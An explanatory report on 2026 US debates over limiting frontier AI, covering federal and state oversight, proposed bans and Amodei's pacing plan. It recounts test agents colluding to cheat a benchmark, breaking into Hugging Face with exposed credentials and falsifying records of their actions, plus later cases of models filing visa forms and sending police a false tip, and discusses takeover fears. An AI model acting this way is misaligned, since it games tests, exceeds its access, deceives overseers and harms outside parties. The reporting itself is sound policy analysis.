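# Calls for AI safeguards and public debate about limits on frontier AI in the United States

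## Frontier AI and how the United States oversees it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. In the United States, those companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. No federal law requires them to ask permission before they build or release a model. Since the summer of 2026, senators, company heads, company employees and political theorists have called for limits, and many of them want the public to have a say before more powerful models arrive. Their proposals range from prohibition to letting the companies regulate themselves. Safeguard is the broad term for these proposals, and it covers any technical measure, company practice or legal rule meant to prevent harm from a model.

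Superintelligence usually means AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. According to Terrill (2026) in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, the US government has also used "Super Intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general since September 2026, and some experts call the name more aspirational than accurate. So a senator who wants to ban superintelligence and an official who praises American SI may be talking about different things.

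### Where a limit could apply

Policymakers have defined frontier models by computing power and by capability. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the state's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning. The law also treats developers with annual revenue above $500 million as a separate class of "large" developers. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses capability instead. It directs federal agencies to build a classified test of models' skill at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to qualify. Computing power is easy to measure in advance but is only an indirect measure of danger. A capability test measures danger more directly, but nobody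 can run it until a model exists, and the public cannot see the order's threshold.

A company first trains a model, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well. Then it deploys the model, or puts it to use. Deployment can be internal, where the company uses the model itself, for example to write its own code, or external, where it releases the model to customers. Testing takes place throughout training and deployment.

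A government could step in at several points. It could cap the computing power used to build a model, forbid or slow certain training runs, set rules for how companies use models internally, or require an authority to license each model before it goes on sale. An early limit would stop a model before much is known about it. Waiting gives the government better evidence, but by then the company has been exposed to the model's risks for months.

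Most existing rules focus on a model's release, because that is what outsiders can see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces this focus to product law, under which a company takes on duties when it sells a finished product. Models used internally don't fit this approach because they can change continually, leaving no fixed version for a regulator to check, and they produce few signs visible to outsiders. Some laws also exempt research without clearly separating it from ordinary use. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) partly closes the gap for internal models by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

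### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, using software tools. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

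OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the intended way. Many of the agents given those programs started looking for ways to cheat.

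On July 8, one agent set up a makeshift message board in a software store that all the agents could reach. About 1,200 agents used it to post more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments to get results that might help the others, even though the experiments would probably ruin their own task.

Within hours, the agents had a working cheat that could produce the flag for any task. They did not submit the flag because they assumed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained it improperly. OpenAI had never built that check. Hoping to learn how the scorer worked, agents looked for records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. On July 10, one of them found working login credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their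 own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack was outside their task. Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and METR found falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, all of them small trials.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, but its cybersecurity filters were switched off for the test. A rule that applied only to released models would not have covered the research model.

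METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions in advance and could redact anything not already public, although METR said it had flagged every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no fee but accepted free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It could not query the main research model, and because the transcripts were far too long for people to read, it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyze them. OpenAI has separately disclosed that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. METR examined neither point. Its report is strong evidence of what the agents did in one week, but it provides very little evidence of whether OpenAI could have prevented it, because METR did not examine whether the company's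 safeguards were adequate.

### Why it changed the politics

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting AI progress to slow down, though he granted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. His other reason was recursive self-improvement: AI systems now do a growing part of the research that produces more capable AI systems, so progress speeds itself up. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same disposition as the one in the incident could use a network of hijacked machines to take over the internet.

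That is a forecast by a competitor of OpenAI who wants rules that would bind OpenAI too. But he wrote that similar, milder incidents had also happened at Anthropic, and his reason for changing his mind does not depend on the forecast. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong. He argued that researchers would now have plenty to study during a slowdown. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot".

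Washington's position on AI oversight had begun to shift before July. In April Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes how the resulting alarm helped push the White House towards the June order. The worry over Mythos was about what people might do with it. In July, however, no person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and most of them ran on a model that no customer could buy. That moved attention from the release of models to what happens inside the companies.

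By mid-September, congressional leaders were fielding questions about the issue, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Trump called the issue a "hoax". Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, rejected that word but wanted industry to write the first rules.

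### Who can act

Congress could set a binding national rule. It could also preempt, or override, state laws. Members have introduced several bills, some with mandatory testing or shutdown powers, but Roll Call reported in mid-September that none had a critical mass of support.

The White House can act faster, but its tools are weaker. Under the June order, a developer may ask whether its model meets the classified threshold, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the White House specified in the order that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. In September Trump added a voluntary safety pact with the leading companies.

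In October, Anthropic told the government that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, and police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had sent them a false homicide tip. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, took a harder tone in response, saying that reporting and repairing such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The statement contains no penalty and cites no statute, so it is hard to tell what would happen to a company that did not report an incident.

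The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a testing center called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was named CAISI until the government changed its term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, studies foreign models and helps industry write voluntary standards. It is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its listed duties do not include approving or blocking models.

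CAISSI is also small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center belongs to the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. Critics fear that politics will influence the center's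 findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money.

States have gone further than Congress. California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models. Courts rule on state laws when someone challenges them. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that the Justice Department joined a suit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

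### Timeline

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months.
- 2023: The Biden White House obtains voluntary safety-testing commitments from leading developers, a precedent that Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) sees continued in Trump's June 2026 order.
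- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announces that the US AI Safety Institute will become CAISI, as NIST (2025) recorded.
- December 2025: Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to the chronology in Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).
- April 2026: Anthropic limits the release of Mythos Preview.
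- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- July 8 to 13, 2026: OpenAI's agents build their message board and attack Hugging Face.
- August 26, 2026: METR publishes its investigation.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for slower progress. Trump dismisses the alarm as a hoax, and also asks the companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact.
- October 9, 2026: The White House declares incident reporting mandatory.
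- November 8, 2026: The Associated Press reports that CAISSI still has no permanent leader.
- December 2026: CAISSI is taking public comments, until February 22, 2027, on draft guidance for measuring how much AI adds to a person's abilities.

### Opposing a rule and resisting debate about it

Some who want limits say that government and industry are resisting the discussion itself. That is a more serious charge than opposing a particular rule, and it needs different evidence. A company that tells Congress a license would delay new medicines is taking part in the debate, even if it is wrong and has money at stake. Johnson's case for self-regulation and Trump's "hoax" post are also ordinary advocacy. Trump's post is contemptuous, but the post itself does not conceal anything, close off a decision or punish anyone.

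Three kinds of conduct point to resistance. One is withholding information the public needs to judge a proposal. CAISSI may be an example. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. NIST still lists draft guidance open for comment and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, but nobody has publicly explained why the safety reports stopped. There can also be good reasons for secrecy. Publishing a threshold for cyber capability might help attackers, and OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited how many raw excerpts of its agents' reasoning METR could print.

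Another sign is removing the place where a decision could be made. Preemption does this if Congress cancels state rules without replacing them, but if it sets a federal standard instead, voters can still take the question to Washington. Moving a question into a closed part of government can have much the same effect as removing the place to decide it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argued that her bill would keep AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open", rather than inside the national security agencies.

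The last is making it riskier to speak out, through firings, lawsuits or threats to a critic's funding. Insults do not count, because anyone who argues in public risks them. The two former officials who described CAISI's new reporting line asked the Associated Press not to name them because they feared repercussions for staff who still work there. Their request is evidence of fear inside the agency, but it does not establish that anyone has retaliated.

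## Prohibition until there is proof of safety and public consent

The people who want the strictest limit on AI want governments to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public consents to it. Their proposal would also give the public the most power over AI.

Their demand grew out of a milder one from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists wanted the labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" and governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs refused. No leading lab paused, and no government required one to. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched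 his own AI company, xAI, within months.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The institute's next appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, was released on October 22, 2025. It sets no time limit and asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and former Trump chief strategist Steve Bannon among the signers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. The Future of Life Institute later counted 71,390. That total includes members of the public, so it is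 evidence of how far the campaign has spread but only weak evidence of how many experts agree.

The Statement gives no way to measure either condition. Scientists could disagree for decades over what counts as a consensus, and "buy-in" might mean a poll, a referendum or an act of Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz noted at the time, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, that the institute's own polling found majority support for the Statement. But majority support for waiting doesn't settle how to establish that a later majority supports going ahead. It is also unclear which country's public the signatories mean.

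### From irreversible harm to the burden of proof

Supporters of prohibition argue that a system that outperforms people at nearly everything might escape human control, and that nobody could put things right if it did. They add that everyone would bear this risk, though almost nobody has agreed to it. They conclude that companies should have to show that superintelligence is safe before building it, rather than critics having to prove that it is dangerous.

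Most safety rules come from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators work out the cause and manufacturers fix it in later planes. A permanent loss of control over AI would leave no chance to apply such lessons. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, therefore wants governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot.

The break-in at Hugging Face gives this limited support. The attack ended and did little damage, so it is evidence only that companies can lose control of AI agents for days. The claim that a stronger system would keep control permanently is an extrapolation, although some people building such systems make it too. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares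 National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

Irreversibility alone cannot justify a ban, because people can imagine almost any technology leading to disaster. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who leads the campaign in Congress, acknowledged in December that the experts' fears might be "misplaced" but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". That reasoning would also have stopped many inventions that turned out fine. Advocates must also argue that the danger is likely enough to take seriously, and their best evidence is that the people building AI say it is.

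Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because people may die of diseases that superintelligence would have cured. Still, a government can lift a mistaken ban and humanity carries on, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. This difference holds only if someone could in fact lift the ban.

The demand for public consent is the most political part of the case. The Future of Life Institute objects in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that companies are pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent". Sanders told his constituents in *Sen. Sanders seeks Vermonters’ views on AI, robotics technology* that the billionaires who own the AI companies "cannot be allowed to play God" and that "these transformational decisions must be made by all Americans."

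Public consent is too much to ask if it means that every person must agree. Nobody individually agrees to the risks of other people's cars or of a chemical plant upwind, and neither would exist if each person had a veto. Such risks are tolerable because an elected government sets the limits, the people exposed get some of the benefit, and anyone who is hurt can sue. Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. Many people benefit from it, but no federal law requires a company to get permission before building a model, and lawsuits could not remedy human extinction.

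This is a good argument against letting the companies decide alone, but a weaker one for a ban. If the public were properly consulted and voted to build superintelligence, the objection about consent would disappear but the danger would remain the same. Americans also cannot consent on behalf of people in other countries, who would face the same risk. Sanders accepts this last point, at least in words, saying he wants "people throughout the world" to determine the future of AI as well.

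Opponents could object, with some force, that patients waiting for a cure never agreed to a ban either. But most people think exposing someone to a new danger requires a stronger reason than withholding a benefit that does not exist yet.

In his December speech, Sanders compared AI companies with a toymaker whose product injures children and a restaurant that makes its customers sick. In both examples the authorities step in after the harm, so the examples support investigations and shutdowns, but not requiring companies to prove safety in advance. His co-sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, made a better comparison when he said that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck", since a food truck generally needs a permit before it opens. Medicines are an even closer comparison, because a drug company has to show that its product is safe and works before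 selling it.

A drug company may develop a drug before proving it safe, but the Statement's signatories want proof before an AI system is developed. That makes sense only if building the system is itself dangerous to people outside the company. That danger has not seemed far-fetched since July, because the attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an unreleased model.

It is hard to say what would count as proof of safety. Scientists would have to agree that a system is safe while nobody is allowed to build it. They could study weaker systems or look for mathematical guarantees, but a doubter can always answer that the prohibited system will behave differently. If no evidence would satisfy the doubters, the conditional ban would in effect be permanent. The case for the ban would be stronger if its supporters said in advance which results would change their minds.

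The companies have accepted part of this burden. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, lists their promises. Anthropic committed in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its technology outran its safeguards. In 2025 Meta wrote that in comparable circumstances it would "stop development," and OpenAI that it would "halt further development." In August 2026 Sanders wrote to the heads of all three companies asking them to keep their promises. In the letter, which Common Dreams excerpted, he urged, "Stop building machines that humans cannot control." Sanders thinks the conditions for a pause have been met, but each company decides that for itself.

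### Sanders's campaign in Congress

Sanders began by calling, in December 2025, for a moratorium on new data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI. In remarks carried by the radio station WCBM, he said it would "give democracy a chance to catch up". In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill to impose the moratorium. The U.S. Senate's draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the bill would also cover upgrades to existing AI data centers and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections.

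In June he proposed giving the public half the ownership of the largest AI companies. After the Hugging Face attack, he shifted his focus from data centers to AI models. He and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and unveiled it on September 23. British lawmakers have a bill with the same aim, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

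Several people who work at the companies endorsed the American bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought the most likely outcome on the present course was an "existential catastrophe for humanity". Their support is some evidence that the fear is sincere, because they would lose their work under a ban, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

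On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". His statement had no legal effect. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, pointed out that only the president can formally declare one, and that the bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. He will then probably chair the Senate's health and labor committee, which would let him hold hearings on AI. The bill would probably still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who has attacked what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, could veto it.

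Sanders also says that the industry's owners have shut the public out of the decision. In *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he complained that AI was getting "far too little discussion" in Congress, in the media and among the public. In his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he objected to a "handful of Big Tech oligarchs" deciding the technology's future "with no democratic input". By December he was urging Congress to stand up to "hundreds of millions of dollars in campaign contributions and lobbying efforts".

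Sanders is right that the owners have gone ahead without asking anyone. It is harder to show from this evidence that they do not want a debate. Congress or the press may be to blame for there being too little discussion, and spending money on politics is a way of taking part in a debate, however unequal. Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have all asked for more government oversight. Sanders has since said that AI became "a major campaign issue all over the country" in the midterms, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

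### What the bill would prohibit, and who could lift it

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to file a plan with the department before developing an advanced model and get its approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor models at every stage, with advice from a board of experts.

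The pause and the ban would end in different ways, and neither matches the Statement.

| Proposal | What would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months pass |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and the public strongly supports it |
| Data center bill | Construction of new data centers | Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI |
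| Sanders and Casar's pause | Development of advanced AI | The new department sets up its rules and reviews |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Superintelligence | No end date; Congress would have to change the law |

The public would have its say on advanced AI through Congress's vote to pass the bill, and officials would decide the rest. The bill is stricter than the Statement on superintelligence, because only Congress could lift the ban, even if there were a scientific consensus and strong support from voters.

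The most serious problem with *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, is its definition of superintelligence. It covers any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. A prosecutor could argue that today's leading models already match people across a broad range of tasks. The Future of Life Institute's text uses a much stricter standard and applies to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The bill would also cover any system able to plan how to disempower humanity and then do it. This criterion is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test for it directly.

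Casar responded that the bill would not pause all AI systems. He also pointed to its ban on "precursor characteristics", which include helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Testers can look for these characteristics, which makes the bill easier to apply, but banning them also widens its scope. OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions in July, so the model behind most of them might already be illegal under the bill. Read strictly, a ban on any capacity to deceive could cover nearly every capable chatbot.

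A company might also discover only after training a model that the bill forbids it. The sponsors seem to expect this, since they would have the department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. But the penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. American courts can strike down criminal laws that do not make clear what is forbidden. The phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks" would be vulnerable to such a challenge, whereas a limit on computing power would be clearer, though cruder.

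### Lost benefits and enforcement

Supporters of a ban say people could keep the benefits of AI without superintelligence. The institute writes of AI tools bringing about a "pro-human AI renaissance", and Casar hopes for "medical breakthroughs". This is plausible under the institute's high threshold, because companies could keep improving many useful systems. It is much less plausible under the bill's lower threshold, because a general model good enough to help cure diseases may also match people across a broad range of tasks. The pause would also delay other advanced models until a new department was set up.

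Some people who share the worry about safety therefore want something narrower. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat who is helping to start a caucus on AI safety, says that doing nothing and banning AI altogether are not the only choices. That is a fair complaint about the debate in Washington, but this bill would not ban all AI, because it would leave less advanced systems alone.

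The technology governance expert Nuala O'Connor, a former chief counsel at Walmart, told Newsweek that it was "uncertain whether there is a legal mechanism" for a federally mandated pause. Her doubt applies more to a president trying to impose one under existing law than to a bill that would create the mechanism. The practical problem is finding violations. A moratorium on data center construction is attractive because inspectors can see a data center, but companies could keep training models in the ones they already have. To catch a forbidden training run, the department would need to see inside the companies and have staff who could understand what they saw.

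Other countries are harder to inspect. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the American pause would not depend on either. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement, mostly because of China.

The advocates' best reply draws on statements by industry leaders. Musk has said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. A company that stops alone loses its place to a competitor, but a federal law would stop all American companies at once. Such a law would not by itself stop foreign companies. For that reason Amodei, who would accept a verifiable pause that was "truly global",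 thinks one is unlikely and wants to slow frontier AI development instead.

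## Slowing down under outside inspection

Dario Amodei wants AI companies to keep building more capable models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up, with outsiders working inside the companies to check that they do. He proposed this approach, which he calls pacing, in September 2026 and turned it into an outline for legislation on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and humanity would lose great benefits. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

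His two reasons for slowing down were the Hugging Face break-in and recursive self-improvement, which he said had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend.

Amodei also gave a democratic reason. He wrote in September that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that pacing would allow "more time for the necessary public deliberations". The Statement on Superintelligence offers the public more, since it makes public support a condition of going ahead. Amodei would give people time, but none of his three steps gives them a forum or a veto, so someone else would have to organize the deliberation.

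### The three steps

The first step is to give outside testers, called embedded evaluators, continuing, employee-like access to every frontier company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Without them, a promise to slow down is hard to verify, because rivals can see when a company releases a model but not when it starts training one. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

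In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei says some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Antitrust law is an obstacle, since competitors who agree to hold back a product can be taken to court.

The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China, while keeping their controls on chip exports. Amodei admits that verifying compliance would be difficult. The steps need not come in strict order, but the later ones depend heavily on the first, because few companies would hold back for long if they couldn't tell whether their rivals were doing the same.

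### An illustration of the backlog

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one team tests new generations of models one at a time and needs six months for each. The first model arrives on day one. The table counts models at the end of each year, just before the next model arrives.

| | A new model every 12 months | A new model every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 1 built, 1 tested, none waiting | 3 built, 2 tested, 1 waiting |
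| After 2 years | 2 built, 2 tested, none waiting | 6 built, 4 tested, 2 waiting |
| After 3 years | 3 built, 3 tested, none waiting | 9 built, 6 tested, 3 waiting |

At the faster rate, the backlog grows by one model a year, and each set of test results is more out of date than the last. The ninth model arrives in month 32, but the team doesn't finish testing it until month 54, when the company already has a model five generations newer.

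Pacing would lengthen the time between models. If a new model came out every six months, the backlog would stop growing, but the three models already waiting would still leave the team 18 months behind. If one came out every twelve months, the team would catch up in three years.

The company could also hire a second team so that testing could start as soon as each model arrived. But each test would still take six months, so the results for one model would come two months after the next model had arrived, and the company might already be using the newer model to build another. The case for pacing therefore depends on how much safety work can't be sped up by spending more money.

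### Five principles for a law

The November outline would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Its five principles, drawn here from Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, are:

1. Risk assessment. A company would assess the risks every time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
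2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. A speed limit. Companies would have to wait before using a much better model to improve the next one.
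5. Pacing. Capability thresholds would stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safety and security had not improved to match.

The second principle goes furthest beyond existing law. California already requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use, but Amodei would let the federal government stop a model that no customer has ever used, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. He wants a well-defined administrative process for such decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

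He also wants federal law to leave most state rules in place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking a lenient law would probably have asked for the opposite on both points.

### What a speed limit would measure

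Recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activity. AI companies have for years used models for dull jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and says no company should do it. It is hard to draw a line between the two because the change from helping researchers to replacing them would be gradual.

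He proposes regulating time instead. A company that trained a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. An inspector would count the days between the end of training and the model's first use in capability research.

Dates are easier to check than degrees of automation, but the rule would still need some definitions that are hard to write. It would have to define when training ends, since companies keep adjusting their models. It would also have to define how much better "significantly" is and which research improves capabilities. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own, during which staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. Much of that work also makes models more useful, and an employee with a deadline would have an incentive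 to classify a project as safety work.

A wait slows development more when generations come faster. If a generation takes a year to build, 60 days is a modest delay. If AI could build its successor in a week, the wait would account for most of the time between models. A 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year and a 90-day wait at most four, compared with 26 under Anthropic's 14 days. These limits hold only if each generation needs the help of the one just before it, since a company could otherwise keep using its older models during the wait.

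In the hypothetical example, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen the gap between models from four months to six or seven, which is enough to stop the backlog from growing. With a 14-day wait, the backlog would still grow by about two-thirds of a model a year.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurd. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations separate today's models from one that Anthropic could no longer stop. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then give humanity 84 days, and only if no progress took place during the waits. On the same assumptions, Amodei's proposal for the law would give 360 to 540 days, which at least reaches the lower end of the "extra year or two" Amodei asked for in September. But six generations is a guess, and Häggström suspects it is far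 too high.

Häggström compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop the car. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. This argument holds only if Anthropic's stopping would delay the outcome. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay from one company stopping might be short. But he also concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so Anthropic's withdrawal might slow its rivals as well.

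### Who agreed, and to what

Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed the September essay within hours, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with it. All five have money at stake. In Huang's case, Nvidia sells the chips on which companies train their models.

The endorsements committed executives to little. Amodei's second step asks companies to slow down together and with the government's help, so a chief executive can support it and change nothing until the others move. Musk's record after signing the 2023 letter is another reason to be cautious about such endorsements. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, experts and former government evaluators said both companies appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own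 safety protocols.

More than six weeks before Amodei's essay, AI staff published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the means to slow down in case the world needs them, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Stan (2026) reported on the letter on July 28 in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the number of signatories later reached at least 1,171. Amodei signed, but the letter predates his essay, so the signatures are not endorsements of his plan.

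The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. They help decide how fast their companies go, so it is fair to ask why they need the government's help to slow down. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, gave the usual answer in a comment beneath the letter: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

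### Pauses at OpenAI and delays at Anthropic

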